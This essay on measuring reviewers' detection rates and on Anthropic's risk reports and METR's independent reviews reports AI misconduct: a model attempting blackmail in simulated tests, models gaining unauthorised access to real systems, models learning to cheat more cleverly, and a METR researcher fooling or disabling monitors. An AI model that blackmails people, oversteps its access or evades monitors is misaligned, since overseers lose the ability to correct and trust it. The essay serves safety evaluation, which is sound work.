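A developer deciding whether to stop a chain can go only by the evidence, and a system may be much more or much less reliable than the evidence suggests. If reviewers find no serious flaw in 300 of a system's reports, its flaw rate is probably below about 1%, provided that they catch every flaw. The system might be perfect, but 300 reports cannot show that. In general, after $n$ reports without a detected flaw, the highest flaw rate that reasonably fits the record is about

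$$\frac{3}{n\,d},$$

where $d$ is the share of flaws that reviewers catch. If they catch only 30%, the same clean record shows only that the flaw rate is below about 3.3%.

### A record that improves as hidden errors grow

In a chain, $d$ can fall from step to step. More capable agents produce more complicated work, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that such agents could also be misaligned in more ways, so there is more to test for. Training may make this worse. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

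Suppose a chain has five generations, each with a 5% chance of introducing a serious new error. Reviewers have a 90% chance of catching such an error in the first generation, but this falls to 30% by the fifth. (These numbers are invented.) If $d_i$ is the chance of catching an error in generation $i$, the chance that at least one error goes unnoticed is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1 - 0.05\,(1-d_i)\bigr) \approx 9.6\%.$$

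| Generation | Chance of catching an error | New error, caught | New error, missed | Any missed error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 3.75% | 1.25% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 60% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 45% | 2.25% | 2.75% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 30% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 9.6% |

If detection stayed at 90%, the final figure would be 2.5%.

A developer who tracks only the errors that reviewers catch would see that rate fall by two thirds and might conclude that training had improved. The record would be the same if the real error rate had fallen from 5% to 1.7% while reviewers kept catching 90% of errors. But the chance of a hidden new error in the fifth generation would then be 0.17% instead of 3.5%.

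With only five generations, there is an 86% chance that reviewers catch no errors in the whole chain. A developer who believes that reviewers still catch 90% of errors would then put the chance of a hidden error at 2.6%, when it is really 9.9%. So a lack of reported problems is weak evidence that the last system is reliable, unless someone has measured the detection rate separately.

The model assumes that developers repair every error they catch and never recheck old work. If reviewers in each generation also rechecked all the work they inherited, with a fresh chance of catching each old error, the 9.6% would fall to 6.3%. More than half of that 6.3% would come from the fifth generation, whose work, like that of the last system in any chain, would have been reviewed only once.

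Real test results can be just as ambiguous. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that several later models never did so in the original test, but warned that knowing about the test might have influenced them, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). The score of zero could mean either that the models behave better or that the test has stopped working.

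### Measuring detection with planted errors

Developers can estimate the detection rate $d$ by planting errors in a batch of work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they plant 20 errors, and reviewers catch 6 of them along with 3 real ones. If real errors are as hard to catch as planted ones, reviewers catch about 30% of both, so the batch contained about ten real errors and about seven remain. The estimate is rough, because catching 6 out of 20 is consistent with a detection rate from about 15% to 52%.

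Developers could also use planted errors to decide when to stop. If each generation has a 5% chance of a serious error, reviewers must catch more than 80% of such errors to keep the chance of missing one below 1%. To be 95% confident that reviewers meet that threshold, developers would need about 14 planted errors if reviewers catch them all, or 22 if they miss one. In the table, the detection rate is already too low in the second generation. Measuring the error rate directly would be much harder because the developer has only five systems to count.

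The estimate is accurate only if reviewers catch planted errors at the same rate as real ones. People plant mistakes they can think of, and other people may find those easier to catch. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, a developer who sees three real errors caught will think two remain when there are seven. Real mistakes that an earlier review missed would make better test material, but by the time they are found, a newer system may be making different ones.

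Developers also have to know that a planted error really is an error, which is difficult for work that nobody understands. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge but non-specialists can't. The specialist provides the right answers, and researchers measure how much AI assistance helps the non-specialists. This is a reasonable substitute for reviewing systems that know more than any specialist, although the results might not carry over.

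METR has begun measuring detection for a related problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one, and another model tried to spot them. The researchers measured how detection depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. METR's longer-term aim, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), is to find scaling laws for automated monitors. If detection declined predictably, developers could estimate $d$ for the next system before relying on it.

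These experiments plant forbidden behaviour rather than unintentional mistakes. A monitor could catch every agent that pursues a second task and still miss a wrong conclusion in a report by an agent that followed its instructions. The blind tests in which teams looked for deliberately flawed models have the same limitation.

### Safe to use and fit to judge

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters for a chain of AI systems because judging the next system is a different job from answering customers' questions, and evidence that a system is safe for one may be weak evidence that it is safe for the other.

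Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance of being misaligned, but one catches 90% of the serious errors in its successor and the other catches 30%. They may be equally safe as chatbots. But if each successor has a 5% chance of a serious error, the first agent would miss one in 0.5% of successors and the second in 3.5%. Even if the second agent were honest, it would report that it had found nothing wrong whenever it missed an error.

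For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues say that if Agent N+1 will do alignment research, the safety assessment of that agent must also estimate whether the research can be judged well enough to support a calibrated assessment of Agent N+2. Assessments are calibrated if, for example, about 2% of the systems given a 2% chance of misalignment are misaligned. The inductive argument for trusting a chain of agents requires that, at every step, the agent has good motives and its research can be judged this well.

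Calibration is hard to check from outcomes. If five systems each had a 10% chance of being misaligned, all five would be aligned 59% of the time, so an assessor who had put each chance at 1% would probably seem right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can predict sets of related events with known outcomes. This would show whether an agent can combine evidence that isn't independent, although success at forecasting other events wouldn't prove that it could assess its successor.

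An agent that fails this part of the assessment could still be useful. Developers could release it as a chatbot and have people or an older agent assess its successor. The older agent would then have to judge a system two steps ahead of it, so this option becomes less attractive the longer developers use it.

### What Anthropic's risk reports rest on

Anthropic publishes its overall case in risk reports, which go beyond the tests in a single model's system card. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the case on misalignment is the most formal of the three.

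Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides that case into eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour broadly and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on:

- experience with its earlier models
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial
- the particular processes used to train these models
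- an alignment assessment of the models themselves

The first argument depends directly on $d$. The record of earlier models is good evidence about the next one if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, but weaker evidence if detection has been falling. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Either would make experience with earlier models a worse guide.

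AI contributed to this evidence. Automated systems monitor how Anthropic's staff use its models, and Anthropic includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review could catch a gap in the argument, but Claude may share blind spots with the models being assessed, so its agreement with the assessment is much weaker evidence than a specific objection would be.

An AI-run check can miss security incidents. In July 2026, after using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from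 January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The four known incidents served as a small test of detection, similar to planted errors. But even a search with only a 50% chance of catching each such incident would find all four one time in sixteen. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like, so finding them again is weaker evidence that the search works than finding four its staff had never seen. Still, the second search was far broader than the first and is much better evidence that no similar incident remains.

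### When the conclusion is right but the evidence is not enough

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's February report, in which the company concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

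METR thought a survey about how staff used the model provided little evidence because of its wording, small sample and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could dramatically speed up research before fully automating it.

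METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Relying on later evidence worked for Opus 4.6, but developers could not safely wait for it if a mistake might cause irreversible harm.

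METR reached a mixed verdict on the August report too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. But if developers don't notice when they cross it, they have less time to prepare.

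Anthropic had finished training two more models by the time METR published this review on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 3 finished training in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, and that unreleased models accounted for much of the acceleration at Anthropic. So an assessment can be accurate about one generation of models while the company is already using a later one to build the next.

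The rules about which models to assess may leave a similar gap. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its process covers released models and, in some cases, models it uses internally, with respect to risks from circumventing oversight. An internal model that makes an honest mistake in judging its successor has not clearly circumvented oversight, even though the mistake could affect every later model.

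Developers can also intervene before a model is finished. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If a safety case were made before training, developers could still change the plan, but the case could not include tests of the finished system. It would have to rely more on what developers had learned from earlier systems.

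### Evaluators with access to the company

The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The reviewers could look for gaps in the report's reasoning but had no separate access to the records behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

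In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun a closer arrangement with METR, giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the team has six members, who have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

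Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, but those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need it.

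Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) argues that the arrangement provides far less independence than bank examiners must have, because companies still decide how much access to give. A company could presumably withdraw access if the findings were inconvenient, which is when outside evaluation would matter most.

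METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was a separate project with different terms. It did not audit the models' reliability, but it shows how hard it can be to reach a firm conclusion even with extensive access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

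They also changed their minds several times about what might limit further progress as they received more detailed information, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If they had stopped earlier, they might have published a different conclusion. Readers can't easily tell whether they should have gone further. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

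Planted errors could help with this problem because the results would be useful even if the details stayed secret. METR has already tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside. One of its researchers, acting in place of an AI model, fooled or disabled the monitors with modest effort, though METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that this would be very hard for current models. An embedded team could similarly plant honest-looking mistakes in alignment research and publish the share that Anthropic's reviewers caught. If the team repeated this for each new model, outsiders could tell whether that share was falling without seeing the research.
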